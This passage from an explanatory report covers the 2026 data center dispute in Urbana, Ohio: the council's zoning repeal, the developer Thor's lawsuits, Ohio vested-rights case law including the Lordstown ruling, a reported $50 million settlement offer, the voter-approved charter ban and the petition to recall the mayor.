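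These steps give landowners and neighbors a chance to object before the rules for their land change. The council also had a practical reason to be patient, because if it had skipped a step, Thor would have had an easy argument for asking a court to throw out the repeal.

### Did the council split in May?

Councilwoman Amy Jumper introduced the referral resolution on May 4. WYSO reported that it passed 4-2, which is odd because the measure had unanimous support two weeks earlier and again in June.

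The council probably did not split over the data center. GatherGov's *Development News for Urbana, Ohio* (2026) reports a 6-0 vote on the data center referral. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council approves public works purchase, advances data center zoning rollback* reports a 4-2 vote at the same meeting, but that vote was on buying the former White's Ford property for the public works department. According to GatherGov, the purchase cost $3 million that was not in the 2026 budget, and council members and residents complained about the lack of public discussion.

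GatherGov's AI-generated summary of the meeting contains some obvious mistakes, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But a 6-0 vote is consistent with the unanimous votes before and after it, and WYSO could have taken its 4-2 figure from the vote on the White's Ford property.

If WYSO was right after all, the two members' reasons are not on record, and they might still have supported the repeal. The resolution only asked the planning commission for a recommendation, and it was an emergency measure, so a member could have objected to the rush.

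GatherGov also reports that many members felt they did not know enough about data centers and wanted the old zoning back while they learned more. At least some seem to have viewed the repeal as a way to gain time, as they had the moratorium in March, even though the repeal would have no end date.

### From the planning commission to the final vote

The planning commission had 60 days to act and took two weeks. It voted on May 18 to recommend the repeal, and city officials declined to comment on the decision, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Planning Commission recommends removing data center zoning changes*.

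The commission, on which the mayor and the director of administration both have seats, voted 7-0. If Mayor Bean cast his own vote, he supported undoing a change that his administration had presented to the council a year earlier and defended in February.

The next day, the council passed an emergency motion to speed up the repeal. The repeal still needed three readings and a hearing, so the council scheduled a special meeting for June 9 to complete them by mid-June.

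The council gave the zoning repeal its first reading on June 2. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana Council advances zoning repeal, cybersecurity plan; approves airport funding requests* calls it Ordinance 4634-26, but later coverage of the final vote calls it Ordinance 4635-26. The article may have swapped the repeal's number with that of a cybersecurity ordinance, which also had its first reading that night.

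The June 9 hearing took place at a fire station before the second reading. Residents and representatives of Cedar Bog spoke about water, wildlife, pollution and traffic, and some also mentioned the volume and frequency of the sound a data center might make, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana residents voice opposition to proposed data center at public hearing* (2026). No member of the public had commented on data centers at the April 2025 public hearing on the ordinance that the council was now reversing.

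The council passed Ordinance 4635-26 unanimously on June 16, in front of one of its largest crowds in recent years. Peak of Ohio reported that people applauded, cheered and hugged. Its article gives no vote count, so it is unclear whether Audra Bean, the only member to oppose the moratorium, voted for the repeal or was absent.

Thor had kept buying land. On June 5 it bought nearly 100 acres that could have given the campus another entrance from Route 68. The planning commission had already recommended the repeal by then, so the purchase looks strange if Thor expected to lose. An earlier contract may have required it to buy the land, or it may have thought it could win in court.

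### What the repeal changed, and how it differed from the moratorium

The ordinance removed data centers as a permitted use by returning the manufacturing chapter of the zoning code to its wording before Ordinance 4621-25. It probably also reversed the 2025 ordinance's other changes to the chapter, including the looser height limits on large parcels, so the repeal affects factories too.

The repeal does not seem to have changed the separate definition of "computing infrastructure providers", which probably helps the city. If data centers have their own category in the code and the M-1 district does not permit it, a developer would find it hard to argue that a data center on the site counts as a warehouse or an office.

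The moratorium was due to expire after a year and applied only to data centers larger than 10,000 square feet. The repeal has neither limit. A small web-hosting company could have opened in the M-1 district during the moratorium, but not after the repeal took effect.

The moratorium's main advantage was that it could take effect sooner than the repeal. The repeal took eight weeks from the first motion to the final vote, and under Urbana's rules a zoning change normally takes effect 30 days after the council adopts it, which would have been July 16. Without the moratorium, Thor could have filed a complete application at any time during those 12 weeks, while data centers were still a permitted use.

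A moratorium can also stop an application already filed. In October 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled unanimously that the village of Lordstown did not have to review a data center site plan filed days before its moratorium, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). Urbana's moratorium came 18 days after Thor's filing. It was up to the courts hearing Thor's lawsuits to decide whether that filing gave the company a vested right, meaning a right to build under the earlier rules.

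During the 30-day wait, the repeal's opponents could also have forced a public vote by gathering signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the city at the last election for governor. There is no sign that anyone tried, and after the scenes on June 16, it seems unlikely that many people would have signed.

Once the repeal took effect, Thor could no longer solve its problem by revising its site plan. The appeals board can grant a variance, an exception to the rules for a particular property, but never for a use that the district does not allow. The code also protects buildings under construction when the rules change, but only if builders have started fixing materials permanently in place. Thor was still trying to get its site plan accepted.

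As a landowner, Thor could have applied to put data centers back on the list of permitted uses. The application would have gone through the same planning commission and public hearing process, then to the council that had just voted unanimously to remove them. Thor instead sued three days after the repeal passed.

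## The developer's lawsuits and settlement offer

Thor filed a federal suit against Urbana on June 19, 2026. It had already sued Urbana in the Champaign County Common Pleas Court, the local trial court, over how the city had handled the project. The county case is narrower and has attracted less attention, but both cases depend heavily on whether the site plan Thor filed in February gave it a right to have the project judged under the old rules.

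### The appeal in county court

The county case is an administrative appeal, in which a judge reviews a local body's decision. Peak of Ohio reported in June that Thor had filed it "earlier this year". Thor probably filed by the end of May, since the zoning appeals board ruled against it in April and Ohio normally allows 30 days for such appeals. Urbana Investment Group and Highland had appealed to the board alongside Thor, but it is unclear whether they also joined the court case.

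Under Ohio law, the judge can overturn a board's decision that is illegal, unreasonable or not supported by the weight of the evidence. A county judge can therefore disagree with the board about the facts, but higher courts have less power to do so. Court News Ohio's *Appeals Court Exceeded Its Authority in Portage County Surface Mining Case* describes a dispute in Streetsboro, where the planning commission refused to allow a sand and gravel mine shortly after the city banned surface mining. The county judge sided with the mining company. An appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that the appeals court had wrongly second-guessed the judge.

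The Streetsboro case is encouraging for Thor because the developer won there even though the city had just outlawed the project. The case also means that whichever side persuades the county judge about the February application will probably keep that advantage on appeal.

Still, winning this case would not give Thor permission to build. The board decided only that the application was incomplete, so the obvious remedy is an order to accept it and send it to the planning commission. Judges can go further when a city has rejected a plan on its merits. In Centerville, a Dayton suburb, a trial court reversed the council's denial of a site plan for a Sheetz gas station and ordered the city to approve it. Urbana's planning commission never considered Thor's plan, so a judge has no such denial to reverse.

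### The federal lawsuit

Thor sued the city, the city council and the zoning appeals board in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio to preserve its ability to go ahead with the project. According to Peak of Ohio, Thor alleges that the city improperly denied its application, then passed the moratorium because of public opposition. The company says that these actions and the board's handling of its appeal violated the city charter, the zoning code, Ohio law and the Constitution.

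Thor's complaint, which WYSO obtained, describes the annexation and the 2025 zoning changes as "successive and deliberate actions" that prepared the site for a data center. The city's timeline supports much of this. But a city can encourage a project and later decide against it, so Thor has to show that Urbana did so too late to affect its application.

Whether the application was "denied" is also in dispute, since city staff only found it incomplete. Thor can argue that the distinction mattered little once the moratorium prevented the company from applying again.

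Thor claims lost investment, delays and damaged business relationships, and says the city deprived the community of jobs and taxes. The damaged relationships could include those with CyrusOne or the data center's unnamed customer. Thor can seek money for its own losses, but it would struggle to collect for any losses to the community.

On the day of the filing, the city said officials had not yet seen the lawsuit, and it declined to comment to WYSO. WYSO reported that the city had 21 days from the filing to respond, which would make the deadline July 10. Federal rules usually count the 21 days from when a defendant receives the papers, so the deadline may have been later. These reports came too early to include the city's formal answer, but its arguments before the appeals board indicate its likely defense.

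Thor also used the lawsuit to answer its critics. In a statement, it rejected "the misinformation and outright nonsense being spread online about data centers", including claims about noise and health. Some of the online claims about water were exaggerated, but Thor did not answer in the statement the more careful questions that opponents had put to the council, such as where the water would come from. The statement also has little bearing on the legal case, because any right Thor may have to build under the old rules does not depend on how much noise the data center would make.

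#### How hard are the constitutional claims?

Developers often find it difficult to win this kind of case in federal court. Bond Case Briefs' *Lifestyle Communities, Ltd. v. City of Worthington, Ohio* (2026) summarizes a suit that a developer brought after Worthington refused to rezone a vacant property for a mix of uses. The developer alleged violations of due process, equal protection and free speech, along with retaliation and a *regulatory taking*, in which a rule restricts land so severely that the government should pay the owner. Early in the case, the district court dismissed everything except the takings claims and a request to declare the zoning unconstitutional.

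Thor starts in a stronger position than that developer, who was asking for zoning the land had never had. Urbana's code allowed data centers on Thor's site when Thor filed. But to win on due process, Thor would generally have to show that it was entitled to an approval, not just hoping for one, and that depends on its February application.

A takings claim would have a different weakness. Thor can still sell the land or use it for a factory, so the city has not destroyed all of its value. A court would probably look at how much value Thor lost, what it could reasonably have expected when it bought the land, and what kind of rule the city imposed.

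#### Why the two cases affect each other

Thor may be able to pursue both cases. In September 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled that the Sheetz developers could bring a second lawsuit against Centerville for blocking their gas station, according to the court's *Daily Case Announcements Archive* (2026). Urbana would have trouble arguing that an Ohio developer gets only one lawsuit.

The county case could still decide part of the federal one. If the county judge finds that the application was incomplete, Urbana will probably argue that Thor cannot reopen the question in federal court. If the judge finds for Thor, the city could face the same argument. The federal judge could also wait for the county court to rule before deciding anything that depends on the city's zoning rules.

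### What Thor says it spent

Thor says it invested more than $19.6 million in reliance on the city's actions. The published prices of its land purchases total about $8.5 million. The other $11 million or so could include engineering, legal work and payments to reserve electricity, but neither Peak of Ohio nor WYSO gave a breakdown.

Thor's purchase of nearly 100 acres in June 2026 weakens its claim. Its total of 230 acres includes that land, which it bought when the repeal was already under way. Thor is very unlikely to have bought the land because it trusted the 2025 zoning to last, unless an earlier contract required the purchase.

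The 2025 purchases fit Thor's account much better, because they came after the council allowed data centers. But Peak of Ohio reported that Thor was also considering other industrial uses that year, so the data center zoning may not have been its only reason to buy.

If Thor won damages, its loss would be smaller than its spending because it still owns the land, and some of the engineering work might be useful to another industrial buyer. But a developer might also seek the profit it expected from the finished project, which could be far more than $19.6 million but would be much harder to prove.

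### The right to build under the old rules

In many states, a developer gets a vested right only after obtaining a permit and spending heavily or starting construction. Ohio's rule can protect a developer much earlier. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), a case about a building permit for an apartment complex, the Supreme Court of Ohio held that the owner's right to a permit was secured "upon the filing of the application for the permit", according to Court News Ohio.

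The rule prevents a city from waiting until it sees an application it dislikes and then changing the law to defeat it. Thor's argument applies the rule like this:

1. From April 2025, Urbana's code listed data centers as a permitted use in the M-1 district, where the site lies.
2. Thor's engineers filed the site plan on February 13, 2026, when that was still the rule.
3. Under *Gibson*, an owner's rights depend on the law in force on the day of the application.
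4. The council passed the moratorium and the repeal later, so neither can apply to Thor's plan.
5. The city must therefore review the plan under the February rules.

WYSO paraphrased Thor as arguing that cities cannot outlaw a use that was allowed when an owner submitted a site plan. Urbana was free to change its zoning for future applicants, so Thor's case depends on the narrower claim that the city could not apply the change to an application it had already received.

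Nobody seriously disputes the first step or the date in the second, but the third step has problems. *Gibson* concerned an application for a building permit, while Thor had filed a site plan. An application must also meet the legal requirements before it can secure any rights. Otherwise a developer could submit a rough sketch whenever a council began discussing new restrictions and keep the old rules in force for years.

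### The city's best reply

Urbana's strongest defense is that Thor had no complete application on file when the moratorium began. The city can cite the appeals board's unanimous ruling and the engineer's remark that the application was not ready, which Peak of Ohio reported.

The timing makes this reply more persuasive because the city can present Thor's application as an attempt to beat the moratorium. Racing to file is legal, and *Gibson* gives developers a reason to do it. But a developer who files early to be protected by the old rules should expect a court to check the paperwork closely.

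A judge would need to compare the application with the code's list of required drawings and documents. Those documents would matter more than the engineer's remark. If the drainage plan or the phase schedule was missing, Thor has a serious problem. If staff objected to something the code did not clearly require, Thor has a good argument that they used "incomplete" as an excuse. Courts have to be careful here, because a city could otherwise defeat any vested right by always finding one more missing document.

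The city could also repeat its argument that the project might need approval as a major subdivision instead. Thor could respond that the city should have settled that before declaring the site plan incomplete.

### The Lordstown ruling

On October 20, 2026, four months after Thor went to federal court, the Supreme Court of Ohio decided a similar dispute in favor of Lordstown, a village in northeast Ohio.

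Bristolville 25 Developer bought land in Lordstown in February 2025 and planned four three-story data centers in an industrial zone. Like Thor, it offered economic benefits, including 120 full-time jobs and $10.8 million for the village's water system, The Vindicator (2025) reported. Bristolville filed a draft site plan on October 20, 2025, when the village's zoning still allowed data centers, according to WFMJ's *Developer takes fight over Lordstown data center to Ohio Supreme Court*.

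The village council was already considering a ban. The day after the filing, the planning and zoning administrator, Kellie Bordner, emailed Bristolville that the ban had received its second reading and that her office could not proceed until the council decided, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). The council passed the ban about two weeks after the filing. The village engineer then began reviewing the draft anyway, but the village's lawyer warned that the new law would probably prohibit the project.

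Bristolville sued the village of Lordstown in November. The village later replaced its permanent ban with a six-month moratorium, which was probably easier to defend, then suspended its review and extended the moratorium through the end of 2026. In its court answer, Lordstown denied that it had improperly blocked the project and said it had repealed the ban, according to WFMJ's *Lordstown answers data center developer’s legal action in Ohio Supreme Court*.

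#### What the developer asked for

Bristolville went directly to the state's highest court and asked for a *writ of mandamus*, an order that makes officials perform a legal duty. It wanted the court to make the village review the site plan under the rules in force on the day it filed. On November 17 the court gave the village four days to respond and ruled out any extension, according to the Supreme Court of Ohio's *Case Announcements* (2025). The decision took another 11 months.

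Mandamus is hard to win because a developer generally has to show that it has a clear right to what it wants, that officials have a clear duty to provide it, and that no other adequate legal remedy exists. Officials usually win if the law is uncertain.

#### Why the court ruled for the village

In a unanimous, unsigned opinion, the court said Lordstown had no duty to continue the review during the moratorium unless the moratorium was unenforceable against Bristolville's filing. Bristolville relied on *Gibson* to argue that it was unenforceable, but the court said the company had not completed the preliminary steps needed to apply for a zoning permit.

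Lordstown has a four-step site plan process. A developer shares its plans, responds to comments from the village engineer and other officials, seeks approval from the planning commission, and only then applies for a zoning permit. Bristolville was still at the first step. The court said the village might have had a duty to act if Bristolville had completed all four.

This rule is hard on developers. Bristolville could not finish the steps because the village had stopped processing its plan, but the court still counted the missing steps against the developer. A council that learns of a project early enough may now be able to pause it before the developer reaches the stage that *Gibson* protects.

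Bristolville also cited *State ex rel. Fairmount Center Co. v. Arnold*, a 1941 case in which an owner's permit for a commercial building had expired before construction began. The city council then passed an emergency ordinance to prohibit the building. The Supreme Court ordered the city to issue a permit because the council had not followed its own process for changing the zoning and the owner would otherwise have qualified. The court found that Bristolville had misapplied both cases.

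Lordstown's mayor, Jackie Woodward, called the decision a victory for "all the municipalities in Ohio" that want to decide such matters for themselves, according to The Vindicator's *High court supports Lordstown leaders on data center* (2026). More than 100 data center moratoriums are in place across the state, the Marietta Times reported, so other councils will try to use the ruling. But the court did not say that a moratorium defeats every pending application, and a developer that has completed its permit application may still be protected.

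### How closely does Urbana match Lordstown?

The two disputes are similar in timing and in how far along the developers were. This comparison is based on Court News Ohio, WFMJ and Peak of Ohio.

| | Lordstown | Urbana |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer filed | A draft site plan | A site plan that engineers reportedly called not ready |
| Council action before the filing | Ban had received a second reading | Members had discussed a moratorium |
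| Time from filing to first ban or pause | About two weeks | 18 days |
| What officials did with the plan | Began a review, then suspended it | Found it incomplete |
| Type of case | Mandamus in the state Supreme Court | County appeal and federal lawsuit |

The ruling helps Urbana a lot, because Lordstown won even though its officials had begun to review the draft, while Urbana's staff and appeals board had both found Thor's plan incomplete. If the county judge agrees that the plan was incomplete, Thor's position looks weaker than Bristolville's.

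The decision could hurt Thor even if its site plan was complete. A large building needs other approvals besides a site plan, and Thor had not yet applied for a building permit. Urbana can argue that Thor, like Bristolville, was still on a preliminary step. Thor would have to show that the site plan is the decisive application in Urbana, perhaps because the code already allowed the use and the commission had only the layout left to review.

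Thor can distinguish its case from Bristolville's in two ways. First, Bristolville had to prove a clear legal duty, but in Thor's county appeal the court decides whether the board's decision was right, which is an easier standard to meet. Second, the Lordstown court did not decide whether a city had violated a developer's federal constitutional rights. A federal judge would still look to the state court's decisions to work out whether Thor had a right under Ohio law.

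The other is that Urbana adopted the moratorium in one night as an emergency, without the planning commission's advice or the public hearing that its code requires for a zoning change. Thor could use *Fairmount* to argue that the moratorium was really a zoning change that skipped the required steps. This argument is probably stronger for Thor than it was for Bristolville, because in Bristolville's case the village had been moving its original ban through several readings. Urbana would answer that a moratorium only pauses applications and leaves the zoning unchanged.

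Even if a court agreed with Thor about the moratorium, Thor would still need an application that was valid before the June repeal took effect, because the repeal went through the planning commission, a public hearing and three readings. Thor might argue that it would have fixed and refiled the February plan that spring if the moratorium had not stopped it. A judge could find this sympathetic, but it is a harder claim than the one in *Gibson*, where the owner had filed for the permit.

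Urbana has the stronger argument on the evidence so far. Thor's best hope is that the city's list of missing items has little substance.

#### A developer with permits

Urbana's voters approved the ban in November 2026, Martinez-Smiley reported. This makes a vested right even more important to Thor, because it could be the only way to build a large data center there without changing the law again. A lawsuit in Trenton may show how well such a right protects a developer against a decision by voters.

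Prologis sued Trenton in federal court that month over a similar ban. The company argues that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project that already has permits (Nissley, 2026, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*). Lawyers for Trenton taxpayers disagree. Construction has continued in the meantime (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*).

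Unlike Thor, Prologis has approvals from before the vote and work under way at its building site. Thor's chances look very poor if Prologis loses, and even if Prologis wins, Thor would still have to explain why an application that the city never accepted deserves the same protection.

### The reported $50 million offer

After suing, Thor offered Urbana a $50 million settlement that would have capped the campus at 2 million square feet, according to the industry directory Baxtel. The claim is plausible, but Baxtel's entry gives no source for it. It also repeats the mistaken February date for the appeals board's ruling, so its details need checking against a local report or the offer itself.

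Baxtel's entry mentions the offer after the June lawsuit and before the November election, which suggests that Thor made it in the summer or fall. The entry gives no exact date, payment schedule or response from the council, and it does not make clear who would pay. Thor would presumably have paid the city, since a limit on the size of the campus makes sense only if the city was going to let Thor build it.

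If so, $50 million would be more than five times Urbana's annual budget and equal to about 17 years of the $3 million in annual tax revenue that Thor had projected. A single payment could transform the city's finances, but payments spread over 20 years would come to $2.5 million a year, less than the projected taxes. If the $50 million included those taxes, the city might have gained little by settling.

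The cap of 2 million square feet would also have been generous to Thor, since it was far above the size of the single building the council had heard about. Single-story buildings with that much floor area would cover about a fifth of the 230 acres. The cap would not have limited electricity use, water use or noise, though a settlement could have set separate limits on each.

Those limits might have been the most useful part of a deal for the city. Residents had complained since February that the companies' assurances were not binding, and Thor would have had a reason to accept binding ones in return for permission to build. The council also had reasons to refuse. It had just voted unanimously to remove data centers from the district, and after the Lordstown ruling it could expect a decent chance of winning in court. The November ban then made a deal even harder, because the council would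 have to find a lawful way to allow data centers after voters had prohibited them.

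## The voters' ban and the petition to recall the mayor

In April 2026, after the Urbana City Council canceled a regular Tuesday meeting, opponents of the data center met at the county fairgrounds. They discussed asking the council to repeal the zoning change, joining a campaign for a statewide ban, starting local ballot petitions, and recalling the mayor and council members, according to Peak of Ohio's *Urbana residents hold public meeting to discuss proposed data center project*. The council completed the repeal in June. On July 7, two residents started petitions, one to amend the city's charter to ban large data centers and the other to recall Mayor Bill Bean.

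### How residents can change the charter

The charter is Urbana's basic law, and the council's ordinances must comply with it. Residents who want to amend it need signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the most recent municipal election, according to WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute*. If the county elections board finds enough valid signatures, the amendment goes on the ballot, and it becomes part of the charter if a majority of those voting on it approve.

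Urbana's 10% requirement was probably in the low hundreds of signatures, because few people vote in city elections. The city's last municipal election was in November 2025, when it elected four council members, according to Peak of Ohio's *Champaign County election night results*. In Heath, an Ohio city of similar size, 2,199 people voted that month, and a charter petition there needed only 220 valid signatures, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban*.

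Collecting enough signatures does not always guarantee a vote. Heath's officials refused to put its proposed ban on the November ballot. In Trenton, residents gathered 336 valid signatures, but the city council declined to send their amendment to the elections board. The dispute was over whether the petition needed signatures from 10% of registered voters or 10% of those who had voted in November 2025. Trenton had 8,197 registered voters, of whom 1,277 had voted, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*. The petition therefore needed about 820 signatures if the 10% applied to registered voters, but only 128 if it applied to those who had voted. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2026) ordered the city to hold the vote, which is consistent with the lower requirement that WYSO described for Urbana.

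### Nicole Nawman's petition

Nicole Nawman, who started the charter petition, lives half a mile from the data center site. She was also the lead organizer in Champaign County for Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group that wants to ban large data centers across the state. The group had just missed a July 1 deadline to get its own amendment on the November ballot. Nawman told WYSO she had learned through the statewide work that residents could also pursue a ban locally.

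Nawman and other volunteers collected signatures in downtown Urbana on a Saturday. One volunteer, Grace Coleman, said she had seen similar disputes elsewhere but never expected one in Champaign County. She also spoke about protecting farmland. By then, Nawman said, the petition had "well surpassed" the minimum number of signatures. Nawman submitted it to the elections board on Tuesday, July 14, a week after she started.

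Voters approved the amendment on November 3, Martinez-Smiley reported. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) gave election-night percentages for several other communities but not for Urbana, where the margin would help show how united the city was. The other results were lopsided, with voters approving bans by about 2 to 1 in nearby Piqua and 80% to 20% in Trenton.

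Even without a margin, the result is better evidence of local opinion than the online petitions from February and March, which people anywhere could sign. Only Urbana's voters could take part in November, and they voted in private, so supporters of the data center did not have to speak in front of a hostile crowd. But the ballot asked about large data centers in general, so voters who might have accepted Thor's project with strict limits on water and noise could not express that view.

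### What the ban adds to the zoning repeal

The council could undo its June repeal in about two months by changing the zoning code again, but undoing the charter ban would require another public vote. That requirement was probably the ban's main attraction for residents who had seen the council allow, pause and then prohibit data centers within 14 months. They were happy with the prohibition, but a new council, or the same one facing an expensive lawsuit, might reverse it.

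The ban is not permanent. Anyone who wants to remove it can use the petition process Nawman used. The Ohio Constitution also lets a city council put a charter amendment on the ballot by a two-thirds vote, which in Urbana means five of the seven members.

The two measures also cover different things:

| | Zoning repeal | Charter ban |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The M-1 district | The whole city |
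| Size of data center | Any | Reportedly above 7.5 megawatts |
| Who can undo it | The council | The city's voters |

A small data center therefore needs only the council's permission, while a large one also needs the voters'. Running constantly, a data center at the 7.5-megawatt limit would use about as much electricity as 6,000 average American homes, which is probably more homes than Urbana has. But that is very small for the industry. In Upper Sandusky, another Ohio city that voted on a ban in November, a company had proposed a 150-megawatt gas plant to supply a data center next door, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. Angela Huffman, a farmer and campaigner who lives nearby, put the cost of that data center at nearly $1 billion, about the same as Thor's.

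Power is a better measure than the 10,000 square feet in the council's moratorium because it is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder to check from building plans. Officials will need to know whether the limit refers to the power a building can draw or the power it uses, and whether several buildings on one site count together. If buildings are counted separately, a developer could propose a row of data centers that each stay just below 7.5 megawatts.

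The city's charter doesn't apply in the surrounding township, so a developer could still look for land there. Some of Thor's land might also fall outside the ban, since the 230 acres the company describes seem to include more than the city annexed.

A drawback of putting a rule like this in a charter is that the council would have to organize an election before accepting a large data center, even if the city's review committee had found a safe way to run one or Thor had offered binding limits that most residents liked. Supporters of the ban would probably say that requiring an election is its purpose, which is understandable given how few people understood the April 2025 votes.

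#### Does it apply to Thor's project?

Nobody involved has said clearly how the amendment would affect Thor's proposal. Nawman said in July that she was not sure. She described the petition as a chance for people to say what they wanted to see where they lived. WYSO asked Urbana's elected officials about both petitions but could not reach Bean, and the council members it contacted either declined to comment or did not reply in time.

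Thor was already arguing in court that the city must judge its February site plan under the rules in force at the time. It would presumably make the same argument about a ban that voters approved nearly nine months later. If a court agreed that Thor had a vested right, the ban might not stop the project. Otherwise, Thor would need voters to change the charter and the council to change the zoning.

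Supporters of similar measures have been unsure about this too. A co-author of Conserve Ohio's statewide amendment said there was no "hard and fast answer" on whether it would cover data centers already under construction, the Marietta Times reported, though he understood that such laws generally do not apply retroactively. In Trenton, Rogelberg reported, the ban was unlikely to affect a four-building campus already under construction, but organizers hoped it would keep out a separate 18-building campus. Voters in Ashville, by contrast, approved a measure aimed at a campus already under construction.

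Thor's project is easier to stop than any of those because Thor has not built anything in Urbana. It is unclear how much an application protects a developer, and the wording of a ballot measure alone cannot settle that.

### The petition to recall Mayor Bean

James Cropper's petition needed more signatures than Nawman's. The requirement was 15% of the votes in the last municipal election, which would be 330 with Heath's turnout. If the elections board certified the petition, Bean would have five days to resign. If he stayed, the city would hold an election on whether to remove him.

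Cropper accused city officials of working with Thor for a year and a half while residents knew nothing about it. He said people felt "obviously lied to but (also) betrayed". He also blamed Bean's administration for the lawsuits against the city and called removing Bean "the first step since he's a leader".

The complaint about secrecy has some basis. City officials had a data center in mind when they proposed the 2025 zoning change, and there is no record that they told the council so at the time. But Cropper's dates are doubtful. The year and a half he described, counted back from July 2026, would have begun in January 2025, when the known developer was Highland. Thor claimed only "more than a year" of work with the city. Cropper also said officials had spent that time settling Community Reinvestment Area agreements, but the city never made one with Thor.

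The council also shares more of the blame with Bean than the petition implied. The mayor has no vote on the council, which approved the zoning change 7-0. Bean bears some responsibility because his administration presented the ordinances and later defended them, but every council member who voted could have asked what "computing infrastructure providers" meant.

The lawsuits are the weakest of Cropper's grounds. Thor sued because the city had stopped the data center, which is what Cropper and the other opponents wanted. A fairer criticism is that the administration encouraged a project without checking whether residents would accept it, which gave Thor a reason to spend money and then sue.

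Cropper also partly blamed residents. He said few people had gone to council meetings before because they thought the city was doing well, and "we got complacent". Bean made a similar defense in February, telling residents that the annexation and zoning had gone through public meetings, Peak of Ohio reported.

By mid-July, Cropper said he had more than half the signatures he needed. Nawman, who had started on the same day, had already passed her target. Half of the recall's 15% requirement is 7.5%, so the recall may have attracted fewer people than the ban. Some residents probably wanted to stop the data center without removing a mayor who had been in office since 2011, although Nawman may simply have had more volunteers.

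It is unclear whether Cropper's petition ever qualified. Martinez-Smiley's November headline referred to voters in the region pushing back against "politicians who support" data centers, but this does not show that anything happened to Bean. The headline is consistent with events in Piqua, where voters recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, a year after the three had approved a data center for Meta. Bean was in a safer position because Urbana had never approved Thor's site plan and had since banned the project.

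#### The law director's resignation

Urbana's law director resigned shortly before mid-July, according to WYSO, which gave no name or reason. The director was almost certainly Mark Feinstein, who held the post in April when the council asked him to draft the repeal.

Feinstein resigned within about a month of Thor's federal lawsuit, around the time the city's answer was due. There is no evidence that he disagreed with the council or that anyone forced him out, and a lawyer can leave a small city's government for many reasons.

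The city lost Feinstein at a bad time. Thor had also taken it to county court in May. Feinstein had advised the city through most of the dispute, and any outside lawyers it hired to defend the lawsuits would have to learn from documents what he already knew. "I don't know how many attorneys are gonna volunteer to jump into this mess," Cropper said.

### Ohio's 21 data center measures

Urbana was one of 18 Ohio communities that voted on data centers on November 3. Together they voted on 21 measures, more than half of the 41 on ballots nationwide. The numbers in this table come from Rogelberg.

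| Measure | Where | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or strict limit on data centers | Urbana and 12 other municipalities | 13 |
| Rezoning of land for a data center | Wilmington | 4 |
| Zoning limits to protect farmland | Monroe and Sprigg townships | 2 |
| Block on a campus under construction | Ashville | 1 |
| Conditions on local tax breaks | Perry | 1 |

Opponents of data centers won all 21, The Highland County Press reported. In Wilmington, about 80% of voters rejected each rezoning. Perry's measure required developers who wanted local tax breaks to accept noise limits and put up a financial guarantee that the village would receive the revenue they had promised, but it did not try to keep data centers out. More than 87% voted for it. Urbana's residents had complained since February that nobody would enforce the companies' promises. Perry's approach addresses that complaint more directly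 than a ban does, though it would not have satisfied people worried about Cedar Bog.

The results were similar in other states. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) quotes a national tally in which the industry won only one measure, in Harwood, North Dakota. Urbana's vote changed the law, but some of the others were only advisory. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed letting the city council approve data centers for AI, but the council did not have to follow their advice.

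People usually organize a ballot measure where they already dislike a project, so these places are not a random sample. But a Gallup poll published in May, which Rogelberg cites, found that about 70% of Americans opposed building data centers in their area. Urbana's voters were therefore fairly typical. Local mistakes such as the city's poor communication explain only part of the result, and the city might have faced a petition even if it had handled everything openly.

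Ohio's councils and townships had also been acting. Rogelberg reports a September count of 125 local moratoriums, and there may have been more by the election. Urbana's was one of the earlier ones and was still in force when the city voted. The charter ban made the moratorium's March 2027 expiration much less important for large data centers.

### Thor's rezoning in Augusta Township

Thor has also faced a petition in Augusta Township, Michigan, where it proposed another $1 billion data center. In July 2025 the township's board unanimously rezoned 522 acres from farming and housing to general industry, against its planning commission's recommendation. A residents' group, Protect Augusta Charter Township, then began collecting signatures to put the rezoning to a public vote, according to Baxtel's *Real Estate Data Center*. The directory lists the development as "In Doubt" and gives no referendum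 result.

Much as in Urbana, residents worried about water, electricity, noise, light and the loss of rural character. Thor's supporters promised up to 1,500 construction jobs and more tax revenue.

But Augusta's residents noticed the rezoning in time to challenge it directly, while Urbana's residents learned what the April 2025 ordinances meant too late to do the same. A referendum like the one Augusta's residents wanted also does less than a charter amendment, because it can cancel one rezoning but does not prevent officials from approving another.

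### Conserve Ohio's statewide limit

Conserve Ohio, an all-volunteer group, wants to amend the state constitution to ban data centers with a peak load of more than 25 megawatts. In April 2026 the state's ballot board let the proposal go forward as a single measure. The organizers then had about three months to collect more than 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of Ohio's 88 counties, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026), which works out to more than 4,500 signatures a day.

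They did not make it, and the group is now aiming for the 2027 ballot. Henry writes in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the limit would rule out most modern data centers. Henry and The Highland County Press give the limit as 25 megawatts "per month" or "a month", which is confusing because a megawatt already measures the rate of electricity use. The limit probably refers to the highest demand in any month.

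The campaign has had much more success locally. Its volunteers adapted the statewide wording for city charters, as Matter News' *The small time data center resistance* describes, and nine communities passed measures modeled on it in November. Urbana's reported limit is less than a third of the statewide one. If both were in force, a 20-megawatt data center would be legal under the state constitution but banned in Urbana. The statewide limit would matter more in the township outside the city, or if Urbana's voters repealed their ban.

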